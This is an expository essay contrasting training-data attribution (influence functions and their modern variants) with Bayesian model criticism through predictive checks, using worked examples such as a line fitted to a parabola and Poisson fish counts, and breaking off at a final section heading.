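# Model criticism as a way of explaining trained black-box models

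## What does training-data attribution leave unexplained?

Model criticism means checking a fitted statistical model for ways in which it misrepresents data. It developed in Bayesian statistics and doesn't require a rival model for comparison. Training-data attribution, which is better known in machine learning, explains a trained model by scoring how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Both are ways to learn about a model too complicated to understand by reading it. An example with five data points shows what criticism supplies that attribution leaves out.

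A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A spam filter takes an email and returns the probability that it is spam. A language model takes text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. An output that spreads probability over all the possible answers is called the model's predictive distribution. Training means choosing the parameters to make the loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. For a model that predicts quantities, the loss is often the squared error, and for a classifier or language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer.

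A black-box model is a trained model whose outputs anyone can compute but whose workings no one can read. The term refers more to legibility than to access. Researchers often have all the model's parameters and can differentiate the loss with respect to each one, as the most widely used attribution methods require. But they can't tell from looking at a billion numbers why the model gave a particular answer.

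### The influence function

Attribution began with outliers in linear regression. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) illustrates the problem with a handful of points along the line y = 2x and one outlier at x = 5, y = 1.2. A least-squares line fitted to all of them predicts every training value poorly. A single point can shift such a line by any amount, so statisticians wanted to identify the point responsible. The direct method is to delete each point in turn and refit the line, which takes one refit per point.

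Influence functions replace the refits with calculus. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning. Suppose that training minimises the average loss over n examples. Add a small extra weight ε to one example z, and the minimum shifts a little. The rate at which it shifts, as ε grows from zero, has a closed form, and the chain rule turns that into the rate at which the loss on some test example changes:

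$$\text{score}(z, t) = -\, g_t^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

Here z is a training example with its label, and t is the test example whose prediction needs explaining. g_z and g_t are the gradients of the loss on those two examples, taken at the trained parameters. Each gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives the change in the loss for a small increase in that parameter. The raised ⊤ means that g_t is multiplied entry by entry with what follows it and the products are added up. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

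It helps to read the formula from right to left. The gradient at z is the pull that this training example exerts on the parameters. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian converts the pull into a movement, and the movement is large in directions where the rest of the training data offer little resistance. The gradient at the test example then converts the movement into a change in test loss. A positive score means that more weight on z would make the test loss worse, so z is harmful to that prediction; a negative score means that z helps. Deleting z is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/n, and the estimated change in test loss from deletion is therefore −1/n times the score. (Many later papers drop the minus sign in front, which reverses the reading.)

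The derivation assumes that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum and that training reached it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets both conditions, and when Koh and Liang retrained such a model on handwritten digits with single images left out, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86.

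### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

A large network's Hessian is too big to store, let alone invert, and most of the work since 2017 has gone into ways around that. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026) describes an open-source attribution library and sorts the main methods by how much of the training run they follow. Influence functions use a single saved copy of the model and an approximate Hessian; EK-FAC and TrackStar are the usual versions. SOURCE splits the run into a few segments and treats each as constant. MAGIC differentiates through the entire run, step by step.

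Attribution methods differ widely in accuracy. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, retrained it 400 times, and compared each method's scores with the resulting changes in loss on 50 test items. The average rank correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. But MAGIC needs the intermediate states of training. If a company releases only the finished model, outsiders can use MAGIC only on their own fine-tuning, not on any earlier training.

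Model size is less of an obstacle than it was. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four graphics processors. But they were testing speed, and used only 512 short training sequences, whereas a pretraining corpus runs to trillions of words.

Influence scores may not measure what most users think they measure. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) examines why the scores match the results of retraining well for logistic regression but poorly for neural networks. Most of the gap came from three sources. Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the influence estimate stays near the current ones. Practitioners add a "damping" term to make the Hessian invertible, which holds the parameters closer still. And networks rarely train all the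 way to a minimum. Bae and colleagues found that the scores do approximate well the effect of removing an example while trying to keep the model's predictions close to what they already were.

Retraining is an unreliable standard for judging attribution. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small image classifiers many times with and without particular training images. They found that the effect of one image was often smaller than the variation caused by random starting parameters and data order. They advise trusting attribution only for the rare pairs of training and test examples where the effect clearly exceeds this noise.

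*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what influential examples contain. It compares GPT-2-type models trained with and without the sentences that have some property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about two named things. It keeps only the test items that the model trained on all the data got right and the other got wrong, so that the removed sentences had to be the reason, and then checks whether influence functions pointed to those sentences. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked examples had the property. For reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") the figure was 30%, while a plain keyword search scored 100%. For facts it was at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top examples for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, such as Paris without France. Many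 of the examples without the property were still loosely relevant, since "the boy hurt his knee" plausibly does help a model with "the boy hurt himself". But a user looking for the source of a fact will often be shown other examples instead.

Other comparisons are also discouraging. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods and found little agreement between those based on gradients, those based on the model's internal states and those based on similarity of wording. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark built on practical tasks, found that no method performed best on every task. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's training data.

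These complaints are about accuracy, and MAGIC suggests that better methods can resolve many of them. Suppose, then, that attribution were exact.

### A straight line through a curve

Someone who does not know the rule y = x² measures y without error at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, then fits a straight line by least squares. The best line is flat, at y = 2, but the true value at x = 0 is 0. Why is the model wrong there by 2?

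With five points, approximation is unnecessary because one can delete each point in turn, refit the line, and see how the prediction at x = 0 changes.

| x | y | Fitted value | Residual (y minus fitted) | Prediction at x = 0 with this point deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |

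Deleting either end point halves the error. Deleting any other point makes it worse, and deleting the point at x = 0 itself makes it worst. An analyst who goes by attribution will therefore blame the two end points. Koh and Liang's formula leads to the same verdict: if the loss is half the squared error, the five scores are 4, −2, −4, −2 and 4. (It understates the size of the effect, giving 1.6 instead of 1.0 for a deleted end point, because a fifth of the data is not a small change.)

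The attribution is right about cause and effect, since the end points did pull the line up. But those points are correct measurements, and removing one does damage. Without the point at x = 2, the best line becomes y = 1 − x, which is closer to the true value at x = 0 but predicts −1 at x = 2, where the true value is 4.

The residuals give a better explanation. In order of x, they are 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, so the line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. No choice of slope and intercept will remove this pattern, because the fault is in assuming a straight line when the data follow a curve. Adding an x² term to the model reduces every residual to zero, including those of the two "harmful" measurements, and deleting any one of the five points then leaves the fit unchanged.

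Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters gives the true distribution of the data. More data of the same kind does not fix it. If each of the five measurements came in twenty identical copies, the best line would still be y = 2 and the residuals would show the same bend. But the attribution to any single example would shrink almost to zero, since deleting one of the hundred points could move the prediction at x = 0 only from 2 to about 1.98.

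Finding the bend in the residuals is a small example of model criticism. In general, a critic picks a feature of the data, works out what the fitted model predicts for it, compares the prediction with the data, and traces any mismatch to an assumption. This does not require a rival model, since someone can see that the residuals curve without having thought of a parabola. A rival model usually comes later, to repair the original.

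If the model allows for scatter around its line, the fitted predictive distribution is a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of about 1.7, and none of the five residuals is surprising on its own. Only their arrangement is suspicious, and five noisy measurements could form a bend by chance. Predictive checks, which compare the real data with data simulated from the fitted model, are the standard way to judge whether chance is a plausible explanation.

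### Two questions

Attribution identifies which data produced a prediction, while criticism identifies where and how the model misrepresents the data. An exact and complete answer to one of these questions can leave the other unanswered. For example, attributing a prediction of a straight-line model involves comparing the model with the one that slightly different data would have produced. Both models are straight lines, so the comparison can't reveal errors that come from using a straight line at all. Criticism reveals these errors because it compares the model with the data.

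Attribution and model criticism can start from the same numbers. In the example, the influence scores are exactly twice the residuals, because the prediction at x = 0 depends only on the height of the line. Ranking the scores picks out two examples, while plotting them against x shows a curve, so the difference is whether the analyst is looking for examples or for a pattern. There is some evidence that practitioners would like more help finding patterns. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed 10 people who work with machine learning and surveyed 31 model developers, and found a general preference for attribution to groups of examples over attribution to single ones. Attribution to a group comes closer to identifying an assumption, but still doesn't identify one.

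Many faults do lie in the training data, and for those attribution gives an answer that criticism cannot. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 young children from the training data so that three of the remaining four were readmissions. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Criticism would have shown that it did badly on children, and in which direction, but would not have led anyone to four particular records among 20,000. Influence scores did, because those four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The model's coefficients, which an analyst might otherwise have checked, did not help, since 14 other features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child.

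Mislabelled data are the clearest case. Koh and Liang flipped the labels on 10% of the emails in a spam data set and simulated a person checking them one at a time. Checking the emails with the most influence on the model repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest training loss. Ranking emails by training loss is a crude form of criticism that lists where the model and the data disagree. It can miss wrong labels because a flexible enough model can memorise them and so agree with the data.

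A developer can also use attribution to decide which training data to change, which a list of the model's errors would not support. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on text rich in biosecurity knowledge, removed the 10% of tokens (words or word fragments) that MAGIC scored as most influential, and retrained. Loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% of tokens at random.

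Neither an influence score nor a single residual shows on its own which kind of fault is present. An influence function does not distinguish Hammoudeh and Lowd's stray point from the end points of the parabola, since all of them pull the line away from other data, but only the stray point should be deleted. Hammoudeh and Lowd also recount that the point with the largest residual is the most likely outlier if errors shift the values, but not necessarily if errors increase their scatter. Identifying the fault requires knowing how the measurements were made or examining the residuals together.

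People working on attribution saw the gap fairly early. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (Khanna, Kim and colleagues, 2018) extended Koh and Liang's approach from single examples to sets, using a measure of similarity taken from the trained model. It ends by proposing, as future work, "the use of model criticisms to provide additional insights into the trained models". Three of its four authors had published a method in 2016 for selecting both representative examples and criticisms from a data set, and the 2018 paper notes that this method had not yet been extended to explaining a model.

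## How is a fitted model checked against data?

A predictive check tests whether chance could have produced a pattern such as the bend in the residuals. The analyst generates artificial data sets from the fitted model, each the same size as the real one, and sees whether the real one stands out among them. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, part of the documentation for Stan, a popular program for fitting Bayesian models, compares this to a line-up in which the real data should be hard to pick out.

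### The procedure

The analyst first fits the model in the usual way, then simulates many data sets from it, which statisticians call replicated data. Next comes the choice of a test statistic. This is any number that one can compute from a data set, such as its average or its largest value. The analyst computes it on the real data and on each replicated data set, and reports how often the replicated value is at least as large as the real one. With enough simulations, that share approaches the tail probability, or p-value:

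$$p = \Pr\left[\,T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y)\,\right]$$

Here y is the real data, y^rep is a replicated data set and T is the test statistic. A p-value near 0 means the model almost never produces a value of T as high as the real one. A p-value near 1 usually means nearly all the model's values are higher, which is also a sign of misfit. The p-value is not the probability that the model is true. It also may not be valid, in the sense of falling below 5% for only 5% of correct models, because the same data have often been used to fit the model.

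A small p-value can come from a small fault. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996), which did most to establish these checks, gives the example of a model built to estimate the advantage of sitting candidates in US elections. The incumbent party's candidate lost in 12.6% of the real elections, while 95% of the simulations gave between 13.0% and 14.3%. Chance does not easily explain that gap, but an error of about one percentage point did not matter for the model's purpose. The paper recommends plotting the real value against the simulated ones, which shows how large a misfit is as well as how rare. Software has made such plots routine, and *Graphical posterior predictive checks using the bayesplot package* (Gabry, 2026) documents many of them.

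The analyst also has to decide what it would mean to repeat the study. Donald Rubin, in a comment printed with Gelman and colleagues' paper, imagines researchers who collect data until a measure of the effect passes 2.5, and who stop at 2.51. That result is what we would expect under a model with no effect if the replications follow the same stopping rule, but it looks surprising if they fix the sample size in advance.

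### Ten counts

Suppose ten visitors to a lake caught 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 fish. A common first model for counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. It has one parameter, the rate λ, and gives a count of k the probability e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. The best-fitting λ is the average of the data, which is 2.

This example can be worked out without simulation. The total of ten such counts follows a Poisson distribution with mean 20, and the probability of a total of 20 or more is 0.53. Each visitor catches nothing with probability e^(−2), or 0.135, so the number of zeros among the ten follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of five or more zeros is 0.006.

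| Test statistic | Value in the real data | Average in replicated data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total catch | 20 | 20 | 0.53 |
| Largest catch | 5 | 4.4 | 0.42 |
| Number of zeros | 5 | 1.4 | 0.006 |

The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on the test statistic. It was bound to pass on the total, because fitting had already matched its total to the data. *BDA lecture 8a*, from Aki Vehtari's course on Bayesian data analysis, gives the general rule that the distribution of a good test statistic depends little on the model's parameters. The variance is a poor choice for a normal distribution, whose parameters set the mean and the variance, but it is useful for a Poisson distribution, where λ has to serve as both. In a simulated example in Stan's documentation, a Poisson model passes on the mean, with p = 0.49, but no replicated data set has a standard deviation as large as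 that of the original data.

The number of zeros also shows what is wrong with the model. The model predicts one or two visitors with no fish, but there were five. The largest catch is ordinary, so the extra spread does not come from a few exceptional anglers. Changing λ would not help either. With λ = 0.7, about five zeros would be normal, but the chance of catching 20 fish in all would be less than 1 in 20,000. The model is wrong to assume that all ten visitors were catching fish at the same rate. An obvious possibility is that some of them weren't fishing, but confirming this would require asking the visitors, because the check can't distinguish it from a lake where some spots yield no fish.

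Gelman and colleagues found a similar clue in an insurance company's records of deaths among policyholders aged 35 to 64. Their model assumed that death rates rise with age at an increasing rate. An overall measure of misfit gave p = 6.3%, which is only weak evidence against the model. But at the oldest ages, the replicated data mostly had higher death rates than the real data. They thought it very likely that the company had screened out some high-risk older people. If so, the assumption could hold for the population but not for the policyholders.

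### Which parameter values to simulate from

Simulating data from a model requires values for its parameters. Bayesian statisticians describe what they know about a parameter with a probability distribution, called the prior before they have seen the data and the posterior afterwards. A check can draw the parameter values from the prior, draw them from the posterior, or use a single best estimate, and each choice tests a different hypothesis.

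| Check | Distribution of the replicated data | Hypothesis tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prior predictive | $\int p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$ | The data came from the whole model, including its prior |
| Posterior predictive | $\int p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta$ | The data came from the model, with parameters like those now thought plausible |
| Plug-in | $p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid \hat\theta)$ | The data came from the model with exactly these fitted parameters |

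In these formulas, θ stands for the parameters and θ̂ for their fitted values. The integrals mean that each replicated data set gets its own random draw of θ.

Box (1980) proposed the prior predictive check in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, and gave an example in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982). Someone about to run ten trials sets a prior that puts the success rate at around 20%. Three successes would be unremarkable, but eight would have a p-value of 0.0013, which casts doubt on the model and especially on the prior. Applying Bayes' theorem without a check would combine the prior with the data and give no warning that they conflict.

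A prior predictive check can expose a bad assumption before there are any data. Stan's documentation describes a model of football scores with a very wide prior, the kind analysts often choose to seem neutral. In 19 of 20 simulated matches between two teams, the difference in score exceeded 100, and it was often in the thousands.

Gelman and colleagues credit Irwin Guttman with the posterior predictive check (1967) and Rubin's *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (1984) with its formal Bayesian definition. For the fish counts, a standard vague prior (a density proportional to 1/λ) gives a posterior for λ with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. The check averages over this posterior and gives a p-value of exactly 0.5 for the total and 0.023 for the number of zeros. The second p-value is higher than the plug-in value of 0.006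 because the posterior includes lower rates, at which zeros are more common, but it is still low enough that the model fails.

Prior and posterior checks can give opposite results. Gelman and colleagues give an example with 100 measurements that have an average of 5.1 and a largest value of 8.1. Their model assumes that the measurements scatter around an unknown centre with a standard deviation of 1, and its prior allows the centre to be anywhere between −100,000 and 100,000. In the posterior check, 149 of 1,000 replicated data sets had a largest value above 8.1, so the observed one is not unusual. In the prior check, 8.1 is far too small, since most replicated data sets have values in the tens of thousands. Gelman and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because the prior was only a rough first guess, which the data replaced with a much more precise estimate.

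The epidemiologist Sander Greenland disagrees with this attitude. In an exchange that Gelman published as *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, Greenland argues that a violent clash between prior and data may come from miscoded data or fraud, and that a posterior check would hide the clash. Gelman replies that the posterior may still be perfectly good for the predictions the analyst wants to make, though he grants that this depends on the predictions. With plenty of data on each of several groups, a model can predict new members of those groups well even if its assumptions about how groups differ are poor, but it will then fail on a new group. Reporting both kinds of check, as Greenland suggests, seems sensible wherever the prior expresses real knowledge.

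Another reason to prefer posterior and plug-in checks is that they are more informative for very flexible models. In *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015) consider a deep belief network, an early kind of neural network that can generate images. A classical test would test the hypothesis that some network of this kind could have produced the data. The network has so many possible parameter settings that hardly any data could refute this. Posterior and plug-in checks instead test whether the particular trained network reproduces the distribution of its training data. Lloyd and Ghahramani also describe a simple variant that uses held-out data.

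The Poisson model could not have passed with any value of λ, so its form was at fault. But a large network that fails a plug-in check might well have passed with other parameter values, and the cause may be too little training or unsuitable training data. The check shows that this network misrepresents the data, but finding out why takes further work.

### Does criticism need a rival model?

Many Bayesians objected to the whole procedure. They thought statisticians should judge a model by comparing it with others, using Bayes' theorem to calculate each one's probability given the data. The Bayesian statistician Harold Jeffreys thought it strange to reject a hypothesis because of a p-value, since a p-value depends on data sets that never occurred.

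Box's answer was that science needs two kinds of inference. Estimation takes a model for granted and works out its parameters, while criticism puts the model itself in doubt. He showed that the two correspond to different parts of a Bayesian model, which gives a joint probability to the data and the parameters:

$$p(y, \theta) = p(\theta \mid y)\; p(y)$$

Estimation requires only the posterior, p(θ | y). But the posterior is calculated by assuming the model, so it can't show whether the model is adequate. Checking adequacy requires comparing p(y), the probability of the observed data under the model, with the probabilities of other data that might have occurred.

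Comparing models with each other does not remove the need to check each one against data. Box imagines three models whose probabilities come out as 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. Suppose a fourth model, which nobody has thought of, is a thousand times more probable than the other three together. Including it would cut the third model's probability to about 0.001. Comparing the original three could not have revealed this, but the third model's residuals might have shown both that it was wrong and what the fourth should look like.

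The dispute resumed in the comments on Gelman and colleagues' paper. Steven Lewis and Adrian Raftery liked the method, but thought it should rarely lead anyone to reject a model outright when no better one was available. They and two other commentators, Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman, quoted Jeffreys's remark that at every date in the history of the law of gravitation, a modern significance test would have rejected every proposed law and left physicists with none. Gelman and colleagues had already compared a model to a defective product. A customer can refuse it even if the shop has no other, and a customer who buys it anyway will still want to know about the defects. Rubin agreed with them, arguing that scientists must be able to measure the failings of Newtonian physics without already having Einstein's theory.

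These positions are closer than they sound. Jeffreys's remark is a good argument against throwing a model away, but Gelman and colleagues were content to keep using a model with known faults, as with the elections. They wanted people to find the faults and report them.

David Draper objected that every choice of test statistic implies an alternative. He said Gelman and colleagues had paid special attention to deaths at age 64 because they already suspected that death rates among policyholders did not keep rising. They admitted having alternatives in mind, but "death rates do not always rise" is not a model, since it does not assign probabilities to data sets. They argued that turning such a suspicion into a model is unnecessary and often impossible. Counting the visitors who caught no fish likewise requires only a hunch that zeros might matter. Draper was right that a critic needs some idea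 of where to look, but the critic does not need a rival model.

Bruce Hill warned that a statistician who is free to choose the statistic can get almost any p-value. Gelman and colleagues saw no need to adjust for the number of statistics tried, because they were describing how a model fits rather than deciding whether to accept it. That defence is weaker when a critic tries a hundred statistics and reports only the worst, since even a correct model will usually look bad on a few of them. Readers of a criticism should know how many others the critic tried. (Automatic methods for choosing the statistic have to deal with the same problem.)

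Gelman later argued more strongly for checking models. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, he and Shalizi (2010) criticize the idea that statistics should end in probabilities for competing hypotheses, because it encourages researchers to compare models without checking any of them. Kruschke, a psychologist commenting on their argument, describes the predictive check as a way to move beyond the set of models an analyst started with. MacEachern, Kim and Lee (2025) write in *Bayesian restricted likelihood and model diagnostics* that model checking and model comparison "ask different questions". Comparison is still the right tool for choosing between two candidates.

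### Checks without a posterior

Predictive checks developed among Bayesians, but they do not depend on Bayesian statistics. In a blog post, *Posterior predictive checking is for non-Bayesians too!* (2026), Gelman explains that he began in 1988 with a practical problem in medical imaging. The task was to reconstruct an image of the brain from gamma-ray counts in 22,464 bins. Gelman and colleagues recount that a standard measure of misfit came to about 30,000, when a correct model should have given less than about 23,000, so the model was clearly wrong. A score of 22,000 from an improved model would have been harder to interpret, because there was no formula for the misfit to expect from such a flexible fit in which no part of the image could be negative.

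The existing plug-in method was to simulate from the single best-fitting image. Gelman averaged over the posterior instead, which he saw mainly as an improvement on that method. When he presented the idea around 1991, Bayesians disliked it because it resembled a significance test, and non-Bayesians disliked it because it was Bayesian. In his post, he welcomes the R package performance, which provides predictive checks for various non-Bayesian models. The 2021 article describing the package has more than 2,500 citations.

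Plug-in checks are much older than this debate. Gelman and colleagues cite a 1954 book in which Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller fitted a model of how dogs learn, simulated dogs from it, and compared them with the real ones. Gelman and colleagues consider such checks useful approximations to their own, but warn that in complicated models, using a single estimate can seriously understate uncertainty about the parameters.

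A plug-in check uses a single set of parameters and needs no posterior, so it can be applied to an ordinary trained network if the analyst can simulate data from it. A language model already generates text at random. For a classifier, the analyst can take real inputs and draw a label for each from the probabilities the classifier assigns, so an email with a spam probability of 0.9 is labeled spam in about nine out of ten replicated data sets. A network that returns a single number with no indication of scatter is harder to check this way, because the analyst must first assume how the data scatter around that number.

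Gelman and colleagues' warning about uncertainty matters less when we check whether a particular network reproduces the data than it did in the fish example. The 2 in that example was an estimate of an unknown rate, so it made sense to allow for other values. The network has no unknown parameters to allow for, because the fitted values define the model we are checking.

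## Can the data that trained a model also test it?

Fitting the fish model guaranteed that it would pass the check on total catch. Any predictive check that reuses the training data can have this weakness to some degree, and the p-value alone does not show how much.

A p-value is valid if it is uniformly distributed when the hypothesis is true. A correct model then gets a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of data sets, below 0.4 in 40% of them, and so on. *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models* (Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura, 2000) compares a p-value whose distribution is unknown to a temperature of 30 degrees with no scale given, which could mean weather for swimming or for skiing.

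### A check that cannot fail

Suppose n measurements come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ and a variance of 1. If the analyst uses a flat prior, which favours no value of μ over any other, the posterior for μ is a normal distribution centred on the sample mean ȳ, with variance 1/n. Each replicated data set starts with a draw of μ from this posterior and then adds sampling error, which contributes another 1/n to the variance of its mean:

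$$\bar y^{\text{rep}} \mid y \;\sim\; N\!\left(\bar y,\ \tfrac{2}{n}\right)$$

If the test statistic is the sample mean, the p-value is the probability that a draw from this distribution is at least ȳ. The distribution is symmetric around ȳ, so the p-value is 0.5 for every data set, whatever distribution the measurements came from.

Now suppose the analyst has n more measurements that played no part in the fitting, with mean ȳ_new. If the model is correct, ȳ and ȳ_new scatter independently around μ, each with variance 1/n, so their difference has variance 2/n. This is exactly what the posterior predictive distribution allows for. The p-value becomes

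$$p = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar y_{\text{new}} - \bar y}{\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This p-value is valid for any n.

For an ordinary neural network, the equivalent is a plug-in check, which treats ȳ as the true mean and simulates new averages with variance 1/n. But the actual difference between the two averages still has variance 2/n, so large differences are more common than the simulations suggest. A two-sided check at the 5% level then rejects a correct model about 17% of the time. With m held-out measurements, the true variance is 1 + m/n times the simulated one, which gives these rates:

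| Size of held-out set relative to training set | Correct models rejected by a plug-in check at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 6% |
| One quarter | 8% |
| Equal | 17% |
| Ten times | 55% |

Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, give a general condition on the size of the held-out set for a check they designed for generative models. If the check uses a single fitted value for each parameter, the held-out set must become negligible in size relative to the training set as both grow. This assumes that the error in the parameters shrinks like one over the square root of the training set size. If a network's error shrinks more slowly, the held-out set must be smaller still. A check that averages over a posterior can use training and held-out sets of similar size.

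The extra rejections are mistakes if the check is meant to test the form of the model, but not if it is meant to test whether these exact fitted parameters generate the data, because ȳ never exactly equals μ and a large enough held-out set will reveal the difference. An analyst who runs a plug-in check on a network with a large test set should therefore expect it to fail, and should look at the size of the misfit before concluding that an assumption is wrong.

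### How much reuse can hide

A p-value stuck at exactly 0.5 is an extreme case. The number of zeros among the fish counts is a more typical one. The posterior check gives it a p-value of 0.023 and the plug-in check gives 0.006. Both understate the evidence against the model, because the zeros helped lower the estimate of λ, which made zeros more probable under the model.

A Poisson model, unlike most models, can be tested without estimating its parameter, λ. Given that the ten visitors caught 20 fish in total, the model implies that each fish was equally likely to go to any of them, whatever the value of λ. The probability that five or more visitors caught nothing is then about 0.0002, a hundred times smaller than the posterior predictive p-value.

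Robins and colleagues worked out when reuse does this damage. If the average value of the test statistic does not depend on the model's parameters, posterior predictive and plug-in p-values are both valid in large samples. Otherwise both concentrate around 0.5, the posterior predictive p-value more strongly. In one of their examples, a model predicts an outcome from a single variable, and the analyst checks whether a second, omitted variable is also related to the outcome. A posterior predictive p-value of 0.25 is unremarkable if the two variables are uncorrelated, but it is strong evidence against the model if their correlation is 0.99, because a correct model would then almost never give a value that low. In some cases the posterior predictive check needed at least a hundred times as much data as the best alternatives to detect the same fault.

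A companion article by Bayarri and Berger (2000), *P Values for Composite Null Models*, has an example with four measurements. Under the model, the measurements have a mean of zero and an unknown variance, and the test statistic is the distance of the sample mean from zero. The posterior predictive p-value never falls below 0.12, however far the measurements are from zero, because moving them farther away also raises the estimated variance.

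Bayarri and Berger propose removing the test statistic's contribution from the posterior before simulating:

$$p(\theta \mid y \setminus t) \;\propto\; \frac{p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta)}{p(t \mid \theta)}$$

Here t is the observed value of the test statistic, and dividing by its probability leaves only the information about θ in the rest of the data. In the example with four measurements, this gives the ordinary t-test, which is valid. The method gives up very little data, but it requires a formula or a good estimate for p(t | θ), which can be hard to get in a complicated model. The analyst also has to repeat the work for each new test statistic.

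### Gelman's reply

Gelman doesn't think there is much to repair in posterior predictive p-values. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, he calls their lack of uniformity "a feature not a bug". In *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* (Gelman, 2013), he explains that a posterior predictive p-value is a direct statement of probability. If the model is right, a value of 0.4 means there is a 40% chance that the test statistic will be higher in tomorrow's data than in today's. He suggests the name "u-value" for a number that is uniformly distributed under a correct model. He assumes that all his models are false, so he has no interest in maximising the chance of rejecting them.

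His first example also has a vague prior that conflicts with the data. The prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 100, and the measurement is 500 with an error of about 1. The fitted model describes the measurement very well, and the posterior predictive p-value is 0.486, but the u-value is 0.0000003.

Gelman also gives an example against his own position. An analyst has only 10 of 1,000 intended measurements, simulates the other 990 from the model, and checks whether the completed data set is skewed. The model almost always passes, even if the ten real measurements are clearly skewed, because nearly all the data came from it. Gelman prefers the u-value in this case, and he advises caution with any test statistic that depends heavily on quantities that come from the model.

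Gelman's argument is convincing for the sample mean, where a p-value of 0.5 correctly indicates that the fitted model reproduces the mean. It is less convincing for the fish. There, 0.023 may be a reasonable prediction about another ten visitors, but 0.0002 is more useful to an analyst who wants to know whether the Poisson assumption is at fault. He also assumes that reproducing the data is an achievement. It often is for a model with a few parameters, but a large network can do it by memorising the data.

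### Repairs that keep all the data

The most direct repair is to work out how the p-value is distributed when the model is correct. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (*Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, 2005) simulate many data sets from the model and its prior, compute the posterior predictive p-value for each, and compare the real data's p-value with these. This uses all the data but requires refitting the model to every simulated data set.

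Recalibration can make a p-value valid without making it informative. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) gives the example of a normal model checked with the sample mean when the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that averaging does not reduce the scatter. The original p-value is close to 0.5 whether the data are normal or Cauchy, so recalibrating it cannot distinguish the two cases. A check on held-out data rejects the normal model with a probability that approaches 1 as the amount of data grows, because the means of two Cauchy samples usually differ by far more than the model predicts.

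Uniform parametrization checks, introduced in 2025, rely on the fact that any probability model can be written as a procedure that turns independent, uniformly distributed random numbers into parameters and data. The analyst draws parameters from the posterior, then works backwards to find the random numbers that would have produced the real data. If the model and its prior are correct and the posterior is computed accurately, these numbers are independent and uniform for a data set of any size.

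In the normal example, the number for measurement i is Φ(y_i − μ̃), where μ̃ is a random draw from the posterior. Too many values near 0 and 1 mean that the data are more scattered than the model allows, and a drift over time means that the measurements are not independent. Deviations from ȳ cannot be independent because they always add up to zero, but the random draw adds just enough noise to make deviations from μ̃ independent. Their average is ȳ − μ̃, which consists only of this noise. A test of the average is therefore valid but has no power, so the sample mean is still useless as a test statistic when the prior is flat.

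The method needs no held-out data and has default tests that apply to any model. Because it controls the false-alarm rate, an analyst who keeps revising a model can divide a total allowance of, say, 5% among successive checks. But the method needs a posterior, so it doesn't suit a network with a single set of fitted parameters.

### What holding data out costs

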